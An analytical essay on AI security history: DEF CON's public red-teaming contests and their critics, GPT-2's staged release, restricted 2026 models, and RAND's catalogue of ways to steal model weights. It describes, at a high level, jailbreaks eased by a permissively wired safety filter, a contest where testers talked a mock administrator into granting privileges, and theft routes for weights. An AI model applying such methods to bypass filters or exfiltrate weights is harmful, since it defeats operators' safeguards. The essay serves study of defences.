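The organisers had written an unusually ambitious card for OLMo, more specific than those of most real models, so that there would be plenty to contradict. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* reports that Cattell called public red-teaming of a model "not possible" while documentation was fragmented and the evaluations in it were inadequate. He was writing in DEF CON's first "Hackers' Almanack", a report on the 2024 convention. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) also reports his complaint that red-teaming missed the "unknown unknowns".

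In May 2025 the village announced a third event, opening with the claim that "AI red teaming is broken". This time participants would write evaluations, tests that a company could run again on its next model. The village still wanted a crowd because developers cannot foresee every attack, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*. For example, nobody expected that a person could evade an AI system by wearing a cardboard box. But the third event seems to have stalled. The village had planned it for DEF CON that August, then said it would run online "in about a month", and the same notice was still on its website in June 2026. For August 2026, AI Village's *Events* listed demonstrations, a capture-the-flag contest and posters on attacks against AI agents, but no GRT.

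Public testing continued outside DEF CON. In November 2024, Humane Intelligence and a Singapore government agency held a challenge on harms specific to different cultures. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), they did so because earlier efforts had been mostly Western. The largest tests moved online. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs such contests, reported that participants in a month-long challenge with Britain's AI Security Institute made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, and 62,000 succeeded. Prizes totaled $171,800. As in 2023, participants did not know which model they were attacking.

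### What the public gets to decide

One criticism of public testing is that it involves the public too late. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. The study was a joint project of the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), whose AI Vulnerability Database was a partner in the 2023 event, so some of its criticism comes from sympathetic insiders. They found that companies invited the public to test existing systems but gave them no direct part in shaping systems still in development. A participant could show, for example, that a chatbot taught history badly, but had no say in whether schools should use it.

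At DEF CON in 2023, the organisers chose the tasks with help from the White House, and the companies decided which models to supply and what the organisers could disclose. In 2024, participants had more freedom to choose a target, but they had to measure the model against a description that the organisers had written. A participant who thought the description's standards were too low had no obvious way to win.

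Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, asked whose values decide what counts as harm, and who does the red-teaming. All four were researchers at Microsoft, and they wrote an essay without new data. They drew on the history of social media, where companies first let their own engineers judge what was offensive and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. Later the companies passed the work to poorly protected contractors, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress. AI companies already use crowdworkers and volunteers in a similar way. Inviting people from marginalised groups to DEF CON brings in knowledge that a company lacks, but it may also mean asking them to explain their own mistreatment without pay.

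Gillespie and colleagues also questioned Cattell's evidence that the 2023 event had been safe. He had arranged for a therapist to be on call and reported that nobody asked for one. They replied that people may need help without asking for it. They seem right that this evidence is weak, but spending 50 minutes persuading a chatbot to make arithmetic errors is very different from spending months reading violent material. They acknowledge that little research exists on how red-teaming affects the people who do it.

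The harshest criticism of red-teaming is that it is "security theater", a show of safety that protects nobody. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) raised this possibility in its subtitle. The criticism applies to some extent to the 2023 event, which gave the companies favourable publicity while the terms prevented anyone from comparing their models. It applies less to GRT2, where the organisers published the raw data and the panel changed the model's documentation in response to what a participant found.

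Cattell mainly hoped to enlarge the small group of people who understood both AI and security, and neither he nor the other organisers claimed that the crowd would make the models safe. He was also pleased that participants could test models legally, without breaking a company's terms of use. Carson told NVIDIA that without a large and diverse community of testers, AI "will just mirror its creators". Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that a company cannot do red-teaming on that scale alone. Singh and colleagues accept part of this defence, agreeing that the events teach people to live with AI models and watch for their failures. Education is probably the 2023 event's best-supported achievement, though it does not address the complaint about who makes the decisions.

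### From breaking in to typing prompts

The people at these events also disagreed about what to call the events. The US military used "red team" for soldiers who played the enemy in exercises, red being the colour of the Soviet Union. Security practitioners adopted the term for people who test a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. A red team hired by a bank might phone an employee and ask for a password, or follow a delivery into the building. Other established kinds of red team argue against a favoured plan, or imagine that it has failed and work out why.

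By 2024 "red-teaming" had a narrower meaning in AI. CSET (2024) reported from DEF CON that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing a language model by typing prompts, while most attendees from security still associated the term with breaking into networks. AI companies had helped to blur the meaning. In its technical account of GPT-4, OpenAI called everyone who tested the model a "red teamer" for simplicity, but acknowledged that the term caused confusion. In 2023 the White House adopted a broad legal definition that covered harmful or discriminatory outputs as well as security flaws.

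Cattell counted himself among those who had misused the term "red team". In the summary of a 2024 talk, which tl;dr sec reproduces, he wrote of "the misnamed Generative Red Team" and argued that checking a model for bias or rude answers is not red-teaming, because there is no adversary. A security practitioner called Will in the study by Singh and colleagues said that much of what passed for AI red-teaming was ordinary quality control that companies should have done before release. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," he said, but to tell companies that they needed a risk assessment.

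These practitioners want more attention paid to everything around the model. Another of them, Ryan, would ask who built a model, what it will connect to, and whether somebody could replace the copy on a public download site with a different one. Testers can't answer these questions by prompting the model. At GRT2, for example, the judges discovered while handling the reports that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, instead of blocking it. This made jailbreaks easier, and the participants had no way to know because they saw only prompts and answers. A traditional red team might well have started by examining that connection.

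Prompting contests are not a good guide to ordinary use either. One practitioner in the study pointed out that red-teamers act like hostile users, so their results do not show how often a normal customer will encounter a failure. Another disliked calling tests for offensive content "red-teaming" because the term implies that the company's users are the enemy.

Others thought the change was justified. Prabhakar told reporters in 2023 that testing AI differs from cybersecurity because it concerns how people interact with the technology. The invented court cases support her view, since testers looking only for break-ins would have missed them. CSET's researchers concluded that both kinds of test are necessary, which seems right. But because the two share a name, a company may do only one and get credit for both.

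The narrower meaning was still in use in 2026. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use collections of hostile prompts. They found that how these practitioners thought about risk led them to overlook who was using the model, in what setting, and in what kind of interaction.

AI agents may bring the two meanings closer together. If a model can open files and change accounts, an attacker can use a well-chosen prompt to break into the organisation that runs it. The 2023 contest included a simple version of this, in which participants talked a pretend system administrator into giving them its privileges. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge tested 44 kinds of harmful behaviour by agents.

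## The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2018 report that proposed assessing risks before publication, had joined OpenAI by the time it was deciding whether to publish its language model GPT-2. Howard noted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that Brundage was heavily involved in the decision. OpenAI withheld the full model at first and justified this with reasoning from computer security.

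### Four models in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it could write the rest of the news story. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, raised the concern that people would use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

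OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the training data. It said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other groups could reproduce the work, but it hoped to gain time for a discussion. It set no date for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, it announced a plan to release larger versions step by step.

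| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four models |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and many articles from that year use those figures.

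During the staged release, four universities and institutes studied the models under agreements with OpenAI. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news stories that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72 per cent of one group found these stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. In a later survey, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase was small, the full model seemed to add little to the existing danger, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release it.

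Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the copies produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, but OpenAI found little sign that anyone was attempting it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment, as they describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Some users talked about misusing GPT-2 after the first wave of publicity, but they showed little technical understanding and nobody seemed to be writing code to misuse the model. The talk had died down by mid-May.

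That evidence covers only some of the possible attackers. Solaiman and colleagues divided them into unskilled people, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. They could observe the first two groups fairly well, but said that they could not monitor the third and that several governments had experimented with language models.

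Machine-written text was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95 per cent of the time. If a language model wrote 10,000 of a website's million posts, a detector with that accuracy on both human and machine text would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be false positives. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more. At 99.9 per cent, the detector would wrongly flag 990 posts on the same website.

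### What OpenAI borrowed from disclosure

OpenAI called its February decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the older name for coordinated disclosure. The decision resembled that practice in that OpenAI warned people about a danger before releasing the means to cause it. The other parts of the practice fit less well, as a comparison with the payroll program that shows clerks one another's salaries makes clear.

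| Part | The payroll program | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | The program does not check who is asking | People tend to trust fluent, plausible text |
| Finder | An outsider who did not create the flaw | OpenAI, which built the tool that could exploit it |
| Vendor | The company that wrote the program | None |
| Patch | New code, after which the attack fails | Detectors, checks on accounts and public scepticism, all of them partial |
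| Deadline | Usually a date agreed in advance | None in February |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose Peter Eckersley had co-written the 2018 report, considered the analogy to coordinated disclosure useless. EFF said that OpenAI had no vendor to approach, because the weakness was in society as a whole. Coordinated disclosure also ends in publication, but OpenAI had announced no plan to publish. And a delay helps only if someone uses it to fix something. EFF expected the risk to grow during the delay, as powerful institutions reproduced the model while the public still did not know what it could do.

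OpenAI answered part of this objection over the following months. It published everything that mattered for using the model, and its partners used the delay to study detection and persuasion. Social networks could also act somewhat like software vendors, since one company can install a detector for millions of users. But no detector stopped the attack the way a code fix removes a software vulnerability. By November, OpenAI had carried out a cautious product launch with research at each step, rather than a coordinated disclosure, because there was never a repair to wait for.

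A closer comparison is with security researchers who write attack software and must decide whether to publish it. Data scientists at Endgame had published their program for disguising malware. In Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, which Endgame published a week after OpenAI's announcement, they explained that they had released the best known defence along with each attack. They also judged that criminals had easier ways to get malware past a detector. They had no such defence against text that fools people, and wrote that there would always be "unpatched" people who were new to the internet.

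### The argument over the decision

Many machine-learning researchers criticised OpenAI, while people who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased, according to CSET. The policy specialists often agreed that GPT-2 was not especially dangerous, but they valued the precedent. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made a similar case in a conversation reported in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), saying that the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered how their products might change democracy and that everyone was now living with the consequences.

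The precedent had some effect. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) listed groups that held back their own models, including the company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but decided not to in order to help establish a norm of caution.

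Other researchers saw a publicity campaign. Journalists had tried the large model before the announcement, but Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, knew of no outside researcher who had. One newspaper told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Mark Riedl, in a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI. He said it had good work to show, had made the work look more impressive by hiding it, and could talk about saving the world.

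Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher whose blog post Zeus News reprinted, thought OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried. But he considered GPT-2 an ordinary step forward that any of dozens of laboratories might have taken within a month or two, so he could not see what withholding it achieved. A reader answered that OpenAI had openly admitted others could soon catch up and wanted the month or two. Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was a poor way to begin a serious discussion. He seems right about the manner of the announcement, since OpenAI had published a short list of possible misuses with hardly any analysis and did not publish a fuller one until August.

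Critics also complained that withholding the model would harm science, because researchers check one another's results by running the code and build new work on published models. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, accepted that OpenAI's reputation would protect this result from doubt, but feared that less honest groups would follow its example. EFF added that companies already had commercial reasons for secrecy, and that the custom of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish. The leading companies have since become more secretive, which supports this concern, although commercial competition would probably have made them so anyway.

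Zhang also argued that publicity is the best defence against technology that can be used to deceive. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop has done little harm, in Zhang's view, because everybody knows about it. He therefore wanted OpenAI to publish the full model, or at least set a firm date for doing so.

The Cornell surveys give some reason to doubt this. People who noticed errors in GPT-2's stories often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. If the public does learn to distrust what it reads, it may also stop believing true reports. Zhang's argument is also a better case for telling people what a model can do than for giving them the model.

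Security practitioners disagreed about the staged release. EFF wanted at least academics to have full access. Endgame's researchers credited OpenAI with starting the discussion, and asked critics not to assume greed or recklessness when an inventor might have reasons that outsiders could not see. They wanted reviewers to examine models that developers thought dangerous, confirm the science, and publish a report with advice on defence. They wrote that governments could rebuild GPT-2 without help, but that developers should probably keep it away from "script kiddies", people who use attack software they could not write themselves.

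Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, could not decide. He compared publishing without warning to a *zero-day*, an attack on a flaw that nobody has had time to fix, and disliked the idea of making that normal in AI. But he estimated that training a copy would take ten rented servers for a month, at about $5,300 each, and that mistakes might double the total to about $100,000. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but most of the people it targeted could not, and Howard thought they would need the same tools to recognise and answer the propaganda.

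### When publication helps defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI noticed that OpenAI's critics were borrowing from computer security too. The Grover team argued that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders need to study attacks, and that secrecy is a weak protection. Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticised OpenAI by arguing that language models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he wrote that they were dangerous and should be accessible for that reason, as in security research. Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model like GPT-2 partly to show that withholding it was futile. Gokaslan objected to OpenAI's delay of several months because security researchers often wait only one month.

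*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks when such arguments are true. Publishing a piece of research may help both attackers and defenders, and its effect on security depends on who gains more. The paper considers whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A published insight mainly helps strong researchers who had nearly found it themselves, while finished code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who cannot pay for the training.

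Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. But they also need a defence to exist, enough people to work on it, and a way of getting it to everyone at a tolerable cost. Software usually meets these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers may well find the same flaw themselves, because flaws are plentiful and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing a flaw after a short delay therefore tends to help defenders more than attackers.

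Publishing a flaw is harder to justify when it cannot easily be fixed. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier defeated the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze was following the customs of computer security, but locks cannot be patched remotely like software, and the only complete remedy was to give up the convenience of master keys. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

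Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI often resembles the locks. Because AI systems imitate people, attacks that use them tend to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack exploited employees' habit of recognising their boss by voice, which a company would not want to remove even if it could. Software might detect the forgery, but somebody would have to monitor private calls and deal with the false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector.

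They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They did not account for the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion alone does not justify keeping a result secret.

They told researchers to disregard the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This part of their method is open to dispute. It is sensible advice for a profession, because otherwise every group could justify publishing by saying that another group soon would. But a group cannot use it to predict what its own restraint will achieve. The Grover team and Leahy held back for a time, while Gokaslan and Cohen published.

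### GPT-2 by that test

For attackers, the test leads to much the same conclusion as OpenAI's own analysis. States could afford to train a copy, and unskilled users could do little with a bare model. Publication mattered most to the programmers in between who might build a spam tool. Copying was also harder than Howard's estimate suggests. Leahy used at least as much computing power as OpenAI, but his *Addendum* (2019) reported that his model was far weaker than the original, and perhaps no more dangerous than the smallest version. He believed the faults were easy to fix, but he would not have needed to fix them if he had had OpenAI's weights.

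Defenders needed the full model's output, because detectors trained on text from a small model did worse on text from a larger one. OpenAI released that output in May, six months before the weights. It also found that RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, detected GPT-2's output better than a version of GPT-2 of equal size. This went against the Grover team's argument that the best detector of machine-written news is the model that wrote it, which would be a strong reason to publish generators. Publishing samples and a detector while withholding the generator therefore gave defenders much of the benefit of a full release at a lower risk.

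This supports a delay in principle, though the danger from GPT-2 itself was probably small. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay may have prevented some misuse, or there may have been little to prevent because the text was still unreliable and a person had to select it. The staged release can't show which explanation is right, because nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

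### Restricted models and undisclosed weaknesses, 2026

By 2026, companies had made central access standard, letting customers use a model without receiving a copy. They could therefore stage a release by choosing which customers got access. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models. The first, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would have access to its most powerful cybersecurity functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

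By restricting a model in this way, the company decides who may use a tool but reveals no flaw, so the restriction is not disclosure. But the delay has a clearer purpose than it had for GPT-2, because the flaws that Mythos finds are in programs, and most programs have somebody who can patch them. If an early user reports a flaw privately and the maintainer repairs it before the details become public, that is coordinated disclosure. The benefit depends on whether maintainers can install repairs before attackers obtain a similar model.

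Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to attack cryptography, and in July 2026 it published two results that named the algorithms. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how large the full cipher's safety margin is. Neither result affected a system in use, so delaying publication would not have protected any users. Cryptographers normally disclose results openly in this way. Outsiders could check both results, but the AES attack was harder to check. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for an attack that recovers keys within hours, as Anthropic's did against a weaker version of HAWK. A small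 theoretical speed-up like the one against AES needs a proof, and an expert to confirm that it proves the right thing.

The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged on 5 December 2026 were more serious. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies wrote that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

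On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had publicly advised a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, without explaining why. Eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the advice that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which did not mention the discoveries. Three days later the two laboratories confirmed that the government had been referring to their work and promised to move their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

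Of the cases in which a laboratory held something back, this one is closest to vulnerability disclosure. The flaws existed before anyone looked for them, and the finders told an authority before they told the public. No single vendor is responsible for the internet's cryptography, but organisations can switch to the US government's post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The difficulty, which Shevlane and Dafoe also saw in Blaze's locks, is that millions of organisations have to replace what they use, and many will take years. If the weaknesses affect encryption rather than signatures, the replacement will also not protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

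Secrecy about the details is easier to defend here than it was for GPT-2, since it gives people time to install a working fix. It is still imperfect, because capable attackers now know that these weaknesses can be found. Howard remarked in 2019 that showing something can be done is often the hardest step in technology. The companies pointed out that laboratories in other countries may find the weaknesses too.

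However, the statement does not complete a coordinated disclosure, because the companies did not promise to publish the details or give a date for doing so. EFF's 2019 objection applies to that omission. The choice of whom to tell also raises a concern that seldom arises with a software vendor. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks codes to gather intelligence, so it could use the knowledge for attack. The companies defended their research by writing that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But cryptographers outside the companies and the governments they informed cannot yet examine these attempts, and a business that must replace its systems in stages does not know which to replace first.

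## The search for security staff to protect AI laboratories, from 2018

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on catastrophic risks, began looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018, a year before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. The expert would work out which protections were feasible for the organisations the foundation funded, help install them, and bring more security practitioners into the field. By June 2019 the foundation had found nobody, and two of its staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, asked people who already worried about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) to consider learning security. Their post, *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible. Muehlhauser had written about the security mindset when he ran MIRI.

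### Security as a way of buying time

Zabel and Muehlhauser argued that as AI improves, states and other skilled attackers will try to steal it from the leading projects, and that some will succeed unless those projects have first-rate defenders. The thieves, who might be malicious or merely careless, could then be the first to use a very powerful system. A theft would also speed up any race. A laboratory a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend several months testing a new model and still be first, but if the rival steals the model, the lead is gone and both may rush. Good security therefore leaves more time for safety work, and they added that a laboratory's leaders will be more willing to spend time on testing if they are confident that nobody will steal the model meanwhile.

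They made a similar argument about biology. A list of the gaps in a country's defences against a disease, written to help close them, could also help a bioterrorist.

They also saw research that security experts could do. Rival laboratories or governments may one day agree to cooperate on AI, and each will want evidence that the others are keeping the agreement. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might let a laboratory demonstrate how it uses its computers without exposing its secrets.

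AI companies will pay to protect their owners' investment from thieves, up to the amount they expect to save, but they have no financial reason to count the harm that a theft would do to other people. Suppose a theft would cost a company £1 billion and everyone else £20 billion, and that a new measure would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 5. On average, the measure would save the company £50 million a year and the public £1 billion. If it costs £200 million a year, a company that thinks only of its owners will refuse it.

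The objection therefore applies strongly to ordinary protection from competitors, which a company would buy for its own sake, and less to expensive protection from states. Even protection from states benefits the public only if the laboratory uses its lead to work on safety. Security staff seldom make that decision, although Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped they would argue for safety from inside the laboratory.

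The job is also harder for outsiders to check than most of the public-interest work that security practitioners had done before. Matt Blaze published his attack on the Clipper chip, and Nicholas Carlini published his attacks on image classifiers. Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted people who were comfortable doing confidential work for long periods, so the public has to trust that those people are doing it well.

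### Why nobody took the job

Senior practitioners told Open Philanthropy that security hiring was a "seller's market". The best candidates could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures, often running large teams at well-known companies. Open Philanthropy's role combined duties at several organisations with different needs. It didn't match any recognised job title and would do less for a candidate's career.

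Some of the difficulties came from the foundation itself. Its staff knew too little about security to judge the candidates. They were wary of hiring the wrong person, who would learn where everyone's systems were weak. They also worried that organisations dependent on the foundation's funding would not feel free to refuse an adviser it sent.

One reader replied that they had hired security consultants more than once and found it no harder than other hiring. The foundation answered that it had tried a few consultants, but they had not met its needs. It wanted someone closer to a security officer, who could work out a threat model that included attacks by states, design partly custom systems for those threats, and train people to use them. Experienced practitioners had found it hard to adapt their usual thinking to such threats.

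Another reader questioned the plan itself, suspecting that people who choose security as a career find it harder to become good at it than people who choose machine learning do. This reader thought the foundation would do better to interest experienced practitioners in catastrophic risks. That might be difficult, because many of the practitioners the reader knew thought the effective altruists were wrong about those risks, even though they worried that surveillance could lead to a lasting totalitarian state. The post's online form for interested experts was a small example of the distance between the two groups, because it required a Google account. A third reader pointed out that people who care about privacy would give up at that point.

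The history of the field partly supports the second reader. Carlini, David Wagner and Bobby Filar were all skilled in security or malware detection before they became known for work on AI, and none of them seems to have taken up that work because they feared a catastrophe. But the foundation had spent sixteen months trying to recruit experienced people and failed, so it had reason to try training newcomers as well.

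Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested training for a few years in a top security team at a company such as Google, or perhaps at an intelligence agency such as the NSA or Britain's GCHQ. A reader with start-up experience doubted that junior government jobs would offer enough variety or good mentors, and recommended red-team work, practice in responding to real attacks, and experience persuading non-technical colleagues to adopt precautions. Another reader had applied for a six-month placement as a security engineer at Google because of the post, and was due to start the following Tuesday.

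The shortage continued in 2023, when the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours put security among the careers it recommended most highly. Its article *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* reported that people at AI laboratories often said security jobs were very important but hard to fill.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

By then AI companies were treating their model weights as the main thing to protect. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), explained why. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Somebody who steals the weights avoids that cost and can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words. The thief can also remove any restrictions and use the model without being monitored. A model's design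 is valuable too, but an engineer can memorise it and leave. Weights fill terabytes of storage, so a company has a better chance of noticing when someone transfers them out.

Sella Nevo, the lead author, and his colleagues interviewed about thirty experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The people they thanked include Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2016 that alignment problems are security problems, and Phil Venables, who had complained in 2019 about the quality of AI security products. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, sorted into nine groups.

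| Group | One example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploit a flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Using existing credentials | Trick an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access controls | Hide a backdoor in the product that checks logins |
| Going round the main defences | Find an extra copy of the weights with weaker protection |
| Attacks specific to AI | Train another model on this model's answers |
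| Unusual access to data or networks | Read signals that leak from the equipment |
| Physical access | Break in with weapons |
| Supply chain | Compromise a vendor that holds sensitive information |
| People | Get an accomplice hired |

Criminals or spies had already used the great majority of these methods on real systems. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others depend on small lapses. Attackers got into the password manager LastPass through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, where the employee had not installed a fix released more than two years earlier. Stopping one kind of attack does not protect a laboratory from the others, so its security staff need to cover all of them.

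### RAND's five levels

The report also gives companies and governments a common scale of five security levels (SLs), each corresponding to a class of attacker. In the past a company could decide for itself how much security it needed, since it would bear most of the loss. RAND argued that this no longer works if a theft could threaten national security, because outsiders then need to know which attacks the company's precautions would stop.

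| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try every system they can find | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Not specified |
| SL3 | Major criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | 4 |
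| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Level 3 is the first that deals with dishonest insiders. A researcher at an AI company might, for example, have a grudge and want to sell the weights. She uses the model every day, but only through a program that runs her experiments without giving her access to the file. The weights are stored on dedicated, centrally controlled machines. For more direct access she needs approval from other people, and she knows that the company monitors such requests. Both software and people check the records for unusual behaviour. If she searches the network for another way in, she may open a *honeypot*, a decoy that alerts the security team when anyone accesses it.

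A criminal gang that takes over the researcher's laptop from outside faces the same obstacles. Guards sweep the building for hidden devices, and the company checks its suppliers, including those that provide the air conditioning. It also pays an elite outside red team to try to break in. The red team can see the system's design and code, and some of its members play the part of the researcher.

Levels 4 and 5 assume that the attacker knows of many software flaws that nobody else has found. At level 4 the company builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. At level 5 it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

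The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought level 3 would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could do much to hinder a determined major state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a company could not keep the weights safe if more than a few dozen people had access, while others considered so low a number unnecessary or impossible.

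Limits on the speed at which data can leave a system were equally controversial. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives defenders time to notice. Some experts thought such a limit would be extremely useful and cause almost no disruption, while others thought it would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

The scale is therefore a summary of informed opinion, and nobody has tested it against the attackers it describes. The layers deserve particular caution, because eight are much safer than one only if they fail independently. Yudkowsky's character Coral had made the same objection to hiding seven keys on one computer.

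A later report from RAND extended the scale to *algorithmic insights*, the ideas that make training work better. It lists 44 kinds of attack and finds insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely through a company. A thief who stole only the insights would still have to pay for training.

### How secure the laboratories were by 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protection for the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures, which also aim to prevent misuse of the model. "Level 3" refers to Anthropic's own scale and is not equivalent to RAND's level 3.

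The difference matters because Anthropic's level excludes some attackers that RAND's includes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, the protections are meant to stop criminal gangs, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use a series of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could yet stop those attackers. It listed ten measures, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The public version of the report blacks out caveats about six unidentified measures, so outsiders cannot tell which of the ten have known weaknesses.

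Outside experts took a similar view of Anthropic and OpenAI. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* summarises a Financial Times report of December 2026 that placed both companies at or below RAND's level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". This need not contradict Anthropic's claim to keep out criminals, because RAND's level 3 also covers disgruntled employees. Anne Neuberger, a former senior NSA official whom RAND had consulted, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen explained that they might be slow to do so because isolating computers and restricting employees' access would delay the development of new models.

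Real break-ins partly support the critics. According to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), the security start-up Hacktron took over the accounts of two OpenAI employees in July 2026. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that the attackers were three researchers in India who used Claude, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. An employee's account would help a thief get started, but at level 3 it should not be enough to copy the weights.

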